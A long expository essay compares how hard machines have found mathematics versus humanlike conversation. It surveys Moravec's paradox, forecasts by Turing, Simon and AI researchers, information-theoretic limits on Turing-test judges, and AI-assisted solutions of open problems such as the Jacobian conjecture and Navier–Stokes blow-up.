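The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed a similar contrast while trying to make machines see and move. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was comparatively easy to give computers adult-level performance on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox, which people often shorten to the claim that what is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa.

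Moravec (1991) reports in *The Universal Robot* that by the early 1970s, reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. When he wrote, computers at Carnegie Mellon University played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, while a robot that could move ordinary chess pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

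Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, human beings and their ancestors have had to see and move to survive, and large parts of the brain have become very good at it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people aren't very good at it yet. Seeing seems easier than abstract thought because people are so much better at it.

Typed conversation requires neither eyes nor hands, so the 1988 version of Moravec's argument gives little reason to think it is hard for machines. In 1991, however, Moravec included common-sense knowledge, along with perception and movement, among the things machines find hard. He estimated that computers were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable in perception and common sense. His example was a medical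 program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. He mentioned Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge in over a hundred million logical sentences, as an attempt to fill this gap.

The evolutionary explanation fits conversation less well than it fits walking. No other animal holds conversations, so conversation is a recent skill, and by age alone it should be grouped with chess. Only the knowledge about objects and one another that people use when they talk is old. A machine that could get this knowledge without evolving or having a body would avoid the difficulty.

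### Narayanan's objections

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan challenged the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. He found that nobody had tested it. Testing it would mean measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then checking whether the two are inversely related. Choosing the sample is the hard part, because researchers who say the paradox holds are thinking of tasks they find interesting.

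Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image, and people rarely discuss them. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. The tasks that get attention are easy only for people, such as football, or only for machines, such as searching the web.

Suppose there are 100 tasks of each of the four kinds, so that difficulty for people is uncorrelated with difficulty for machines. If researchers keep every task on which people and machines differ but only 10 of each kind on which they agree, the correlation becomes about −0.82 (−1 is perfect opposition). The paradox would then look like a strong law, even though there is no correlation in the full list of tasks.

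This objection weakens the paradox as a general law more than it weakens a comparison of two particular tasks. Whether proving theorems is easier than chatting doesn't depend on which other tasks are included. But the objection does mean that the paradox gives no independent support to the old argument, since mathematics and conversation may be among the cases that inspired the paradox.

Narayanan's other main objection is that reasoning in general isn't easy for machines. The programs that Moravec admired solved problems such as stacking blocks, but this kind of symbolic reasoning works well only in narrow domains with a complete set of rules. Reasoning about the open world takes common sense, which the paradox itself counts as hard for machines. Narayanan speculates that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the skills underlying it.

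He also gave an example of such a prediction failing. People cited computer vision as a hard problem for AI until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, and mostly needed faster hardware. The same could happen with other tasks considered hard for AI.

Narayanan called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, though he allowed that he could be wrong. Ten months later, in 2026, Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which makes his claim hard to maintain as a claim about all reasoning. He also said that AI was far from replacing human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. The proof is relevant to the part of research that consists of proving stated conjectures, but has almost no bearing on law.

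It supports another of his suggestions, that a lack of verifiers may limit AI reasoning. An AI can't write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which ones are good, as a chess program can with its games. Mathematics provides that kind of feedback. Narayanan divides domains into closed ones like chess and open ones like law, but it is unclear where mathematics belongs, because it has fixed rules but no fixed set of ideas. If he counts it as closed, he can keep his view, but closed domains then include some of the hardest problems people have worked on.

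He listed NP-complete problems among the tasks that will probably always be hard for AI, and said that researchers therefore work on easier, approximate versions. This also needs qualifying, because finding a short proof is NP-complete, but machines can do it for theorems that are far from the worst case.

### Learning to imitate by predicting text

Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Moravec were thinking mainly of machines that people would have to supply with knowledge. Conversation has no rule-based verifier, but people have left an enormous amount of writing in which they address one another, explain things, argue and tell stories. A language model learns by predicting this writing, and predicting what a person will write next is already a form of imitation.

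The toy box example shows how prediction can teach common sense. After "The box was in the pen", a story might go on to say that John climbed in to get it. A model that treats the pen as a writing tool gives this continuation too low a probability, so training adjusts its internal numbers. Millions of other passages, about toys in playpens and pens in pockets, have a similar effect. Weaver's N words came from the text being translated. A language model also uses what it has learned from other texts, and it takes word order into account, so it can distinguish the two inkstand sentences.

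Bar-Hillel had little faith in this route. His demonstration is an appendix to *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), a long paper that devotes a section to criticising the overestimation of statistics. For a long time, the results supported his view. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced 1,200 test items, each with a sentence and two translations that only common sense can decide between. Translation systems based on neural networks chose correctly at most 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT and GPT-2, early language models trained on large amounts of text, stayed below 72%. *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) later confirmed that adding knowledge from pretraining to translation systems helps with common-sense reasoning.

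Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers prediction central to modern AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that most other techniques harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He calls the predictor a compressor, and Greene (2026) explains why in *Compression and Intelligence*. A word to which the model gave a high probability takes few bits to store, so a model that predicts text better can also store it in less space.

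### How far a model is from a person

Suppose people who hear "How are you?" answer "fine" half the time, "good" a quarter of the time and "tired" a quarter of the time. A model gives these replies probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the model is from the people. For each reply, divide the people's probability by the model's and take the natural logarithm, then average the results according to how often people give each reply:

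0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.4) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.2) ≈ 0.05

The divergence is zero if the model's probabilities match the people's exactly, and otherwise it is positive.

Pretraining reduces this number. The model's average loss on human text is the sum of the KL divergence and the unpredictability of people's own choices, which no model can remove. In the example, with natural logarithms, the loss is 1.09, of which 1.04 is unpredictability and 0.05 is divergence. When the loss on a fixed set of texts falls, the divergence falls by the same amount. It is hard to tell how much divergence remains, because nobody knows exactly how unpredictable people are.

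Models' predictions have recently been improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, so the figures don't show how much better the models became at predicting conversation.

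A low loss also describes the raw model and may not describe the chatbot that people talk to. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code, solve science problems and be a helpful assistant. A stranger in a chat room doesn't usually behave like a helpful assistant, so this training can make a model less like the people it would have to imitate.

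### Why length matters

Small differences add up over a conversation. Suppose a judge chats with one partner, who is equally likely to be a person or a machine, and has to say which. Let δ be the KL divergence between the person's next message and the machine's, given the conversation so far, and suppose that it is the same for every message. A limit on the judge's accuracy follows in three steps:

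1. The best possible judge knows how likely each partner is to produce any given transcript, and always picks the likelier one. This judge is right ½ + ½V of the time, where V is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the partners behave identically and 1 if they never produce the same transcript. In the example, V is 0.15. The best judge guesses "machine" after "good" and "person" otherwise, and is right 57.5% of the time.
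2. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that V is at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence. In the example, this limits the judge to 57.9%, which is only slightly above the true figure.
3. The divergences of successive messages add up, so D = nδ after n messages from the partner. The judge's own messages add nothing, because a judge who doesn't know who is there behaves the same way towards both.

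The best judge is therefore right at most ½ + ½√(nδ/2) of the time. With δ = 0.01 and eight messages, nδ/2 is 0.04 and its square root is 0.2, so the limit is 60%. The table gives the limit for longer conversations and for a machine that is ten times closer to a person.

| Messages from the partner | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 53% |
| 50 | 75% | 58% |
| 200 | 100% | 66% |
| 500 | 100% | 75% |

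A machine that is ten times closer can talk for ten times as long before the limit on a judge's accuracy reaches the same level. But with any fixed difference, however small, the limit eventually stops ruling out a perfect judge, so passing for five minutes is a much weaker achievement than passing for a year.

In a three-party test, the judge has more evidence because they see both partners. If the divergence is also δ when measured from the machine's side, the limit becomes ½ + ½√(nδ), where n is the number of messages from each partner. For δ = 0.01, the limit is 64% after eight messages from each and 85% after fifty.

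These figures are upper bounds and don't forecast how well anyone will do. Real judges don't know the probabilities and may miss differences, so only experiments can show how much they gain from a longer chat. The value of 0.01 is an illustration, and a demanding one, because it allows an average divergence of only 0.0005 per piece in a message of 20 words or pieces of words. On OpenAI's code, the loss fell by roughly 0.12 per piece in the nine months after February 2026, so the earlier models' divergence must have been at least that large, well over a hundred times more. If models are anywhere near as far from people in conversation, the formula would allow an ideal judge to be nearly certain after a single message. Machines that pass short chats would then owe much of their success to the limits of human judges.

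δ may also change with the subject the judge chooses, contrary to the assumption that it stays the same. Small talk about the weather may produce almost no divergence, while a question that depends on obscure everyday knowledge may produce a great deal. A judge could learn less from fifty messages about the weather than from telling the story of Little John and asking whether he could have carried the pen home in his pocket.

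## Early attempts and forecasts

Researchers have predicted since the 1940s which human abilities machines would acquire first. Comparing their predictions with what happened shows how well the old argument has worked and how often a program's early success misled people about what would come next.

### Turing's predictions

In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing listed five fields for a thinking machine without a body: games such as chess and bridge, learning languages, translating languages, cryptography, and mathematics. He favoured games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent translation and mathematics, because they need little contact with the outside world. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive, since it is the most human of these activities, but that it depended too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible.

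Turing's case for mathematics was that a machine can do it without eyes or legs. His argument does not depend on fixed rules or checkable answers, so it would apply equally to conversation if a machine could learn a language from text alone.

In 1950, Turing forecast that by about 2000 a machine would win at least 30% of five-minute imitation games. He expected this to take about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes. He could write about 1,000 digits of program a day, and at that rate some sixty people would need fifty years to fill the storage by hand. He therefore suggested teaching the machine instead.

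Turing gave a much later date in a BBC radio discussion, which the Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/6* dates to January 1952. When the mathematician Max Newman remarked that a machine would need a long time to stand any chance "with no questions barred", Turing answered that it would take at least 100 years. The two forecasts are compatible because fooling an average interrogator for five minutes is much easier than fooling a jury that can ask anything.

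Newman also doubted that a machine could invent a concept such as the general idea of number, which covers whole, real and complex numbers. Turing replied that a machine could combine words more or less at random and score the combinations for merit. He said this would be "shockingly slow", but the machine could begin with something easy, such as grouping rain, hail, snow and sleet as precipitation.

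### Simon's important theorem

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet address in Pittsburgh that he had prepared with Allen Newell. It was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints long passages. Simon and Newell made four predictions, none about conversation. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

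Simon and Newell divided problems into well-structured ones, which known methods can solve, and ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. Checking a proof was simple, but they thought finding one took the creative and intuitive work of a scientist. They believed they had begun to explain how people do such work. Ease of formalisation was not their reason for choosing mathematics.

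Their main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program they wrote with J. C. Shaw to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It worked backwards from the theorem, using rules of thumb to choose what to try. One theorem it proved was (p ⇒ ¬p) ⇒ ¬p, which says that a statement implying its own negation is false. The program found an axiom of similar shape, (p ∨ p) ⇒ p, or "if p or p, then p". Putting ¬p in place of p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) ⇒ ¬p. In *Principia*, A ⇒ B is short for ¬A ∨ B, so ¬p ∨ ¬p is the same as p ⇒ ¬p, which completes the proof.

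The program was also an attempt to imitate people. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would predict how a person performs on a given task and which mental processes they use.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reports that the Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems. A program by the logician Hao Wang, which was not designed to think like a person, proved all 52 in under five minutes. The theorems belonged to propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", which has a mechanical method for testing any statement. To test p ⇒ (q ⇒ p), for example, the method starts by assuming it is false. An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so p is true and q ⇒ p is false. By the same reasoning, q is true and p is false. But p can't be both true and false,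 so the original statement is true. Each step removes one connective, so the method always finishes with either a proof or a counterexample.

Wang's result suggests that copying people was a disadvantage in this part of mathematics. It also shows that Simon extrapolated from a poor sample, because success on problems that a routine can solve is little evidence of success on problems for which no routine exists.

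Herbert Gelernter made a similar mistake. In 1960 he wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1963 they were not. His geometry program proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed this proof, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD.

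### The Robbins conjecture

The best early candidate for Simon's theorem came in 1996. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins proposed this equation as part of a short set of axioms for Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not":

¬(¬(x ∨ y) ∨ ¬(x ∨ ¬y)) = x

The equation holds in ordinary logic. The expression ¬(x ∨ y) is true when x and y are both false, and ¬(x ∨ ¬y) is true when x is false and y is true. One of them is therefore true exactly when x is false, so negating their "or" gives x. Robbins asked whether all the laws of Boolean algebra follow from this equation and the rules that the order and grouping of an "or" don't matter. Mathematicians, including the logician Alfred Tarski, tried to answer this question without success.

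William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after about eight days of computing. It combined known equations to get new ones and discarded those that grew too long. It stopped when it derived a condition that another researcher, Steve Winker, had shown to be sufficient. People had supplied the question and part of the proof, but no one had found the missing steps.

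The proof did not lead to a series of similar ones. EQP handled only equations, and few mathematicians needed the result. Nearly 25 years later, Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?* quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that computers had "never solved a hard problem on their own". It also reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, expected computers to out-reason mathematicians by 2099.

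### ELIZA and the Winograd schemas

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, swapped words such as "my" for "your", and put the pieces into a stock reply. If someone typed "I am worried about my exam", a rule for "I am" could produce "How long have you been worried about your exam?" If ELIZA found no keyword, it used a filler such as "Please go on."

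ELIZA had no knowledge of exams or anything else. Weizenbaum had it play a therapist because a therapist can ask a patient to talk about boats without seeming ignorant of them. Users supplied the common sense themselves, assuming there was a reason for each reply.

Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. She knew it was a program, so the story shows that people readily confide in machines, but not that they mistake them for people. Judges trying to tell the difference have an easier time, and researchers now use ELIZA as a weak baseline in Turing tests.

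In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that would be harder to pass with tricks. It used pairs of sentences modelled on an example by Terry Winograd. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," for instance, the program has to say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so counting which words usually appear together should not help. The difficulty is much like that of Bar-Hillel's box in the pen, but here every question has an agreed answer.

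The best entry in a 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge competition got 58% right. By 2019, a language model further trained on tens of thousands of similar sentences got about 90%. Nobody had programmed in the fact that large objects don't fit into small ones. The score did not mean the model could pass for a person in conversation, since deciding whether a pronoun refers to a trophy or a suitcase is a much narrower task. Two of the test's designers later helped write a history of it, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

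### Lenat's change of direction

Douglas Lenat worked on both mathematical discovery and common sense. His program AM, described in his 1976 Stanford doctoral thesis, looked for new concepts and conjectures but couldn't prove anything. It resembled the machine Turing had described to Newman, except that some 250 rules of thumb guided it.

AM started with about 115 simple concepts, such as sets and equality. It kept a list of possible tasks, each with a score for how interesting it seemed, and always worked on the most promising one. A task might be to find examples of a concept, or to broaden or narrow a definition.

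AM reached the prime numbers by starting from collections of objects, from which it arrived at whole numbers, and then at addition and multiplication. One of its rules was to study the inverse of an interesting operation, which for multiplication leads to the divisors of a number. Another was to look at extreme cases, so it collected the numbers with very few divisors, including those with exactly two, which are the primes. AM then found from examples that every number it tried was a product of primes in only one way, and that even numbers seemed to be sums of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture from 1742.

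AM's later concepts were mostly worthless. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, whose basic operations are close to those of mathematics, so a small change to a short definition often gave another sensible concept. As the definitions grew longer, a small change nearly always gave nonsense. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's published account did not match what the program did, which makes it hard to tell how much of the discovery was AM's own.

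Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change its own rules of thumb. It designed fleets that won a tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981 and 1982, but it too stopped making discoveries. Lenat concluded that such programs stop learning because they know too little to begin with. AM knew about little besides sets, whereas people understand a new idea by comparing it with the many things they already know.

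In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project in Austin, Texas, to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a logical language. He hoped that after roughly ten years the program would have enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading. Lenat liked to tell a story about a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc's knowledge base stated that people have no electrical parts, but the program treated the razor as part of Fred, so it asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. Someone then had to add the missing knowledge.

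By 2017 Cyc contained over 24 million statements and had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work. Turing had estimated that writing a conversational program by hand would take 3,000. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never learned mainly by itself or led to a machine that could pass as human.

Later developments only partly support Lenat's diagnosis. Language models learned much everyday knowledge from text and then became good at mathematics, as he might have expected. But AM's trouble with long definitions came from the way it represented concepts, and everyday knowledge would not have fixed it. Judging new concepts also remained hard. In 2020 Quanta Magazine described a neural network that proposed more than 50,000 formulas. Tens of thousands were duplicates, and the network's makers could not yet prove the more interesting ones.

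### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 a survey asked AI researchers for dates for 32 tasks. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report these times until the researchers thought a machine had a 50% chance of succeeding:

| Task | Years from 2016 | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Work as a telephone banking operator | 8.2 | 31 |
| Write a new song that passes for a particular artist's | 10.8 | 41 |
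| Write a New York Times bestseller | 33 | 27 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 33.8 | 45 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 | 31 |

Publishable theorems came last of all the tasks, only about two years before the forecast date for machines that do everything better and more cheaply than people. This reverses the order in the old argument, but the question was about the wide task, which required the machine to work autonomously and to generate the theorems as well as prove them. The survey also had no question about passing as human in conversation. About thirty people answered each item, so the ten-year gap between bestsellers and theorems is rough.

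The 2023 round was far larger, with 2,778 researchers and around 250 estimates for each task. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents still placed proving publishable theorems among the last tasks machines would achieve, shortly before 2047, their forecast for machines outperforming people at everything. Respondents gave an even later date for a new task, solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems without further human input.

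ChatGPT came out between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers predicted earlier dates for many milestones in the second survey. AI Impacts reports that the date for a machine-written bestseller fell to about 2030. Comparing typical answers to identically worded questions, the bestseller came about six years closer, while the forecast for publishable theorems didn't change. Researchers had evidently concluded from a chatbot's fluent prose that machines would soon write novels, but not that they would soon do mathematics.

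*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveys experts and the public every month. When forecasters considered whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, the more optimistic pointed out that mathematics has clear structure and checkable answers. Doubters replied that such problems need new concepts, which the current kind of AI could not supply.

In the panel's spring 2026 round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Software resembles mathematics in that one can often test whether the result works. The median expert's date for AI that beats very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2050, 20 years later.

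### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: wins 30% of five-minute games | about 2000 | mid-2020s |
| Turing, 1952: survives unrestricted questions | 2052 or later | not yet due |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 1967 | beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 or 2026 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey: Putnam competition | 2050 | 2025 |
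| Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey: publishable theorems | 2059 | proving them, by 2026 |

Which task came first depends on whether the Robbins conjecture counts as an important theorem. If it does, machines reached Simon's goal 29 years late and Turing's about 25 years late, so theorem proving came first by nearly three decades, close to the 33 years between the predicted dates. If "important" means a result that mathematicians had wanted for a long time, passing as human in a short chat came first by about a year, because Alpöge and Claude didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis until November 2026. Even that proof doesn't quite meet Simon's wording, because he expected the computer to discover the theorem as well as prove it, and Riemann had stated this one in 1859.

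I would put more weight on the later date, because EQP's success did not carry over to other problems.

By 2026 general-purpose models could handle research questions across many fields. In the second round of First Proof, a test set by mathematicians, the best model got six or seven of ten research problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. People chose the problems, so the part of the 2016 task about generating the theorems remains largely unmet.

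The forecasters of the 1950s underestimated how much computing mathematical discovery and imitating people would take. Computers with the 10⁹ binary digits of storage that Turing thought imitation would need were ordinary by 2000. But GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 2,800 times as much storage at 16 binary digits each.

Pessimists made the opposite mistake with the same small machines. Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Simon's chess program in 1960. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that another program had since beaten Dreyfus. He also complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity could do.

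Forecasters in the 2020s were more often too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that both groups underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on two tests of knowledge and reading. Short-range forecasts have done better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that the combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks.

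Hardly anyone predicted that one kind of program would both do mathematics and imitate people. Turing's list, Simon's predictions and the survey questions all treated mathematics and language as separate projects, each with its own date. Lenat came closest to connecting them, but he expected people to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. The language models that passed as human in short chats learned such knowledge by predicting text, and models of the same kind later proved theorems after further training.

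## Open mathematical problems solved with AI, 2025–2026

### From contest problems to research

General-purpose language models went from the level of the best school students to solving famous open problems in about a year. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary prose and kept to the contestants' time limit. A year earlier, AlphaProof wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean and took up to three days on a problem.

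Contest problems are a relatively easy test, because the setters already know a solution and choose problems that a talented teenager can solve in about ninety minutes. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research for First Proof. They had found the answers but not published them, so no model could have trained on them. OpenAI first thought six of its model's ten answers were probably right, then lowered the count to five after experts found a mistake in one.

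FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, tests models on hard problems with definite answers that a program can check. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The benchmark gives credit for a correct answer regardless of how the model reached it, whereas solving an open problem requires an argument that convinces people who don't know the answer.

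### Two counterexamples

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The four corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and the four corners of two unit equilateral triangles sharing a side give five. A 10 by 10 grid with unit spacing has 180. Erdős found that larger grids with a carefully chosen spacing do a little better, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Under this conjecture, for any exponent c above 1, even 1.01, the largest possible number of pairs is below n^c once n is big enough.

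An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. It showed that for some fixed exponent above 1, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that beat the limit. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported at the time in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse. The determinant measures how much the map stretches area near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) recounts that over the summer Levent Alpöge reported a counterexample that Anthropic's Fable model had found. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions.

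A counterexample of this kind is a short list of polynomials. Anyone can calculate the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means that it has no inverse. In July 2026 the Fields medallist Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the example is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. For 87 years, then, the conjecture had allowed the quick and certain check that the old argument relies on, but nobody had a good guess to check.

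### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. One of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can blow up, meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. Blow-up also occurs in much simpler equations. If x starts at 1 and always grows at the rate x², then x = 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at time 0.5, 100 at time 0.99, and grows without limit as t approaches 1. In a fluid, viscosity works against such growth, and for a long time nobody knew whether it always prevents blow-up.

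In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that blow-up can happen. TechSpot puts the computing cost at millions of dollars. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes the result as a case of the prize problem and reports a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about US$15 million on computing to find a solution. OpenAI denied this. If the allegation is right, two mathematicians contributed to what looked like a machine's unaided work. The dispute shows how hard it can be for outsiders to measure the human contribution.

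Buckmaster and Alpöge produced their own result two months later. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists it among three announcements of 20 November. With heavy use of AI, they proved blow-up for a fluid on which no outside force acts, and formalised the proof in Lean. Their strategy was one that specialists had expected might work:

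1. Look for a flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales. Under the Navier–Stokes equations, a copy half as large runs four times as fast and has twice the speed. If the first round takes one second, the rest take 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into 4/3 of a second, and the speed doubles each time.
2. Use a computer to build a flow that almost satisfies the equations and almost repeats in this way.
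3. Prove that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one.

The last step is like showing that 2 has a square root near 1.414. Since 1.414² is slightly less than 2 and 1.415² is slightly more, an exact root must lie between them, even though nobody has written out all its digits. The same kind of argument takes far more work for a fluid, because the unknown is a whole flow instead of one number.

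### OpenAI's release of 6 October

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics, having posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) collected the figures four days later. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. 42% of the problems had a complete certificate in Lean.

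| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Some result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases only | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% |

Someone who picked a problem from the list at random therefore had about a 1 in 11 chance of finding a result for it and a 1 in 17 chance of finding a full solution.

An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%, compared with 9.3% on this list of 4,000 problems. The difference probably comes mostly from the choice of problems, since famous questions are harder than modest ones. The 9.3% rate therefore depends on the difficulty of the list as well as the model's ability. It also can't be used to compare the model with people, because the list included only open problems, and people had already solved the ones they found easier.

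Counting failed attempts also raises the cost per result. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took the equivalent of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth $100 to $1,000, which is too little for the 10,000-agent swarms that OpenAI had used before. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, 4,000 attempts cost $400,000 to $4 million in total, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result and $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. Each result or full solution would still have cost little compared with a mathematician's salary for the months or years that such problems usually take, and far less than the Navier–Stokes work.

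Humans also contributed little. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a weekly digest on AI and the practice of science, cites Quanta Magazine as reporting that most of the October results came from a single prompt. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, along with a condensed account of the model's attempts. For the other problems, outsiders cannot tell how close the model came on the roughly 3,600 it failed to solve, or whether flawed wording made some of the 4,000 questions impossible to solve.

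Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on that scale as normal in frontier mathematics. Reading the papers was a bigger obstacle. A mathematician quoted in Information Age tried to read the proof that solved one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin.

Some of the results depend on one another. One concerns polynomial equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The model's 62-page proof extends this to solutions in fractions, a question that had been open for decades. The proof uses two other results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.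 An error in the proof of either result would also invalidate this one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Near a large number x, about one whole number in ln x is prime. Adding up these odds predicts 37,607,950,281 primes below 10¹². The actual count is 37,607,912,018, about 38,000 fewer. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √x, which is one million when x is 10¹².

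Bernhard Riemann reached the conjecture through the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1 and extends naturally to complex numbers. Each zero of the function in the strip where the real part β is between 0 and 1 adds a wave to the error in the prime count. The wave grows about as fast as x^β. Riemann thought it very probable that all the zeros in the strip lie on its centre line, β = 1/2.

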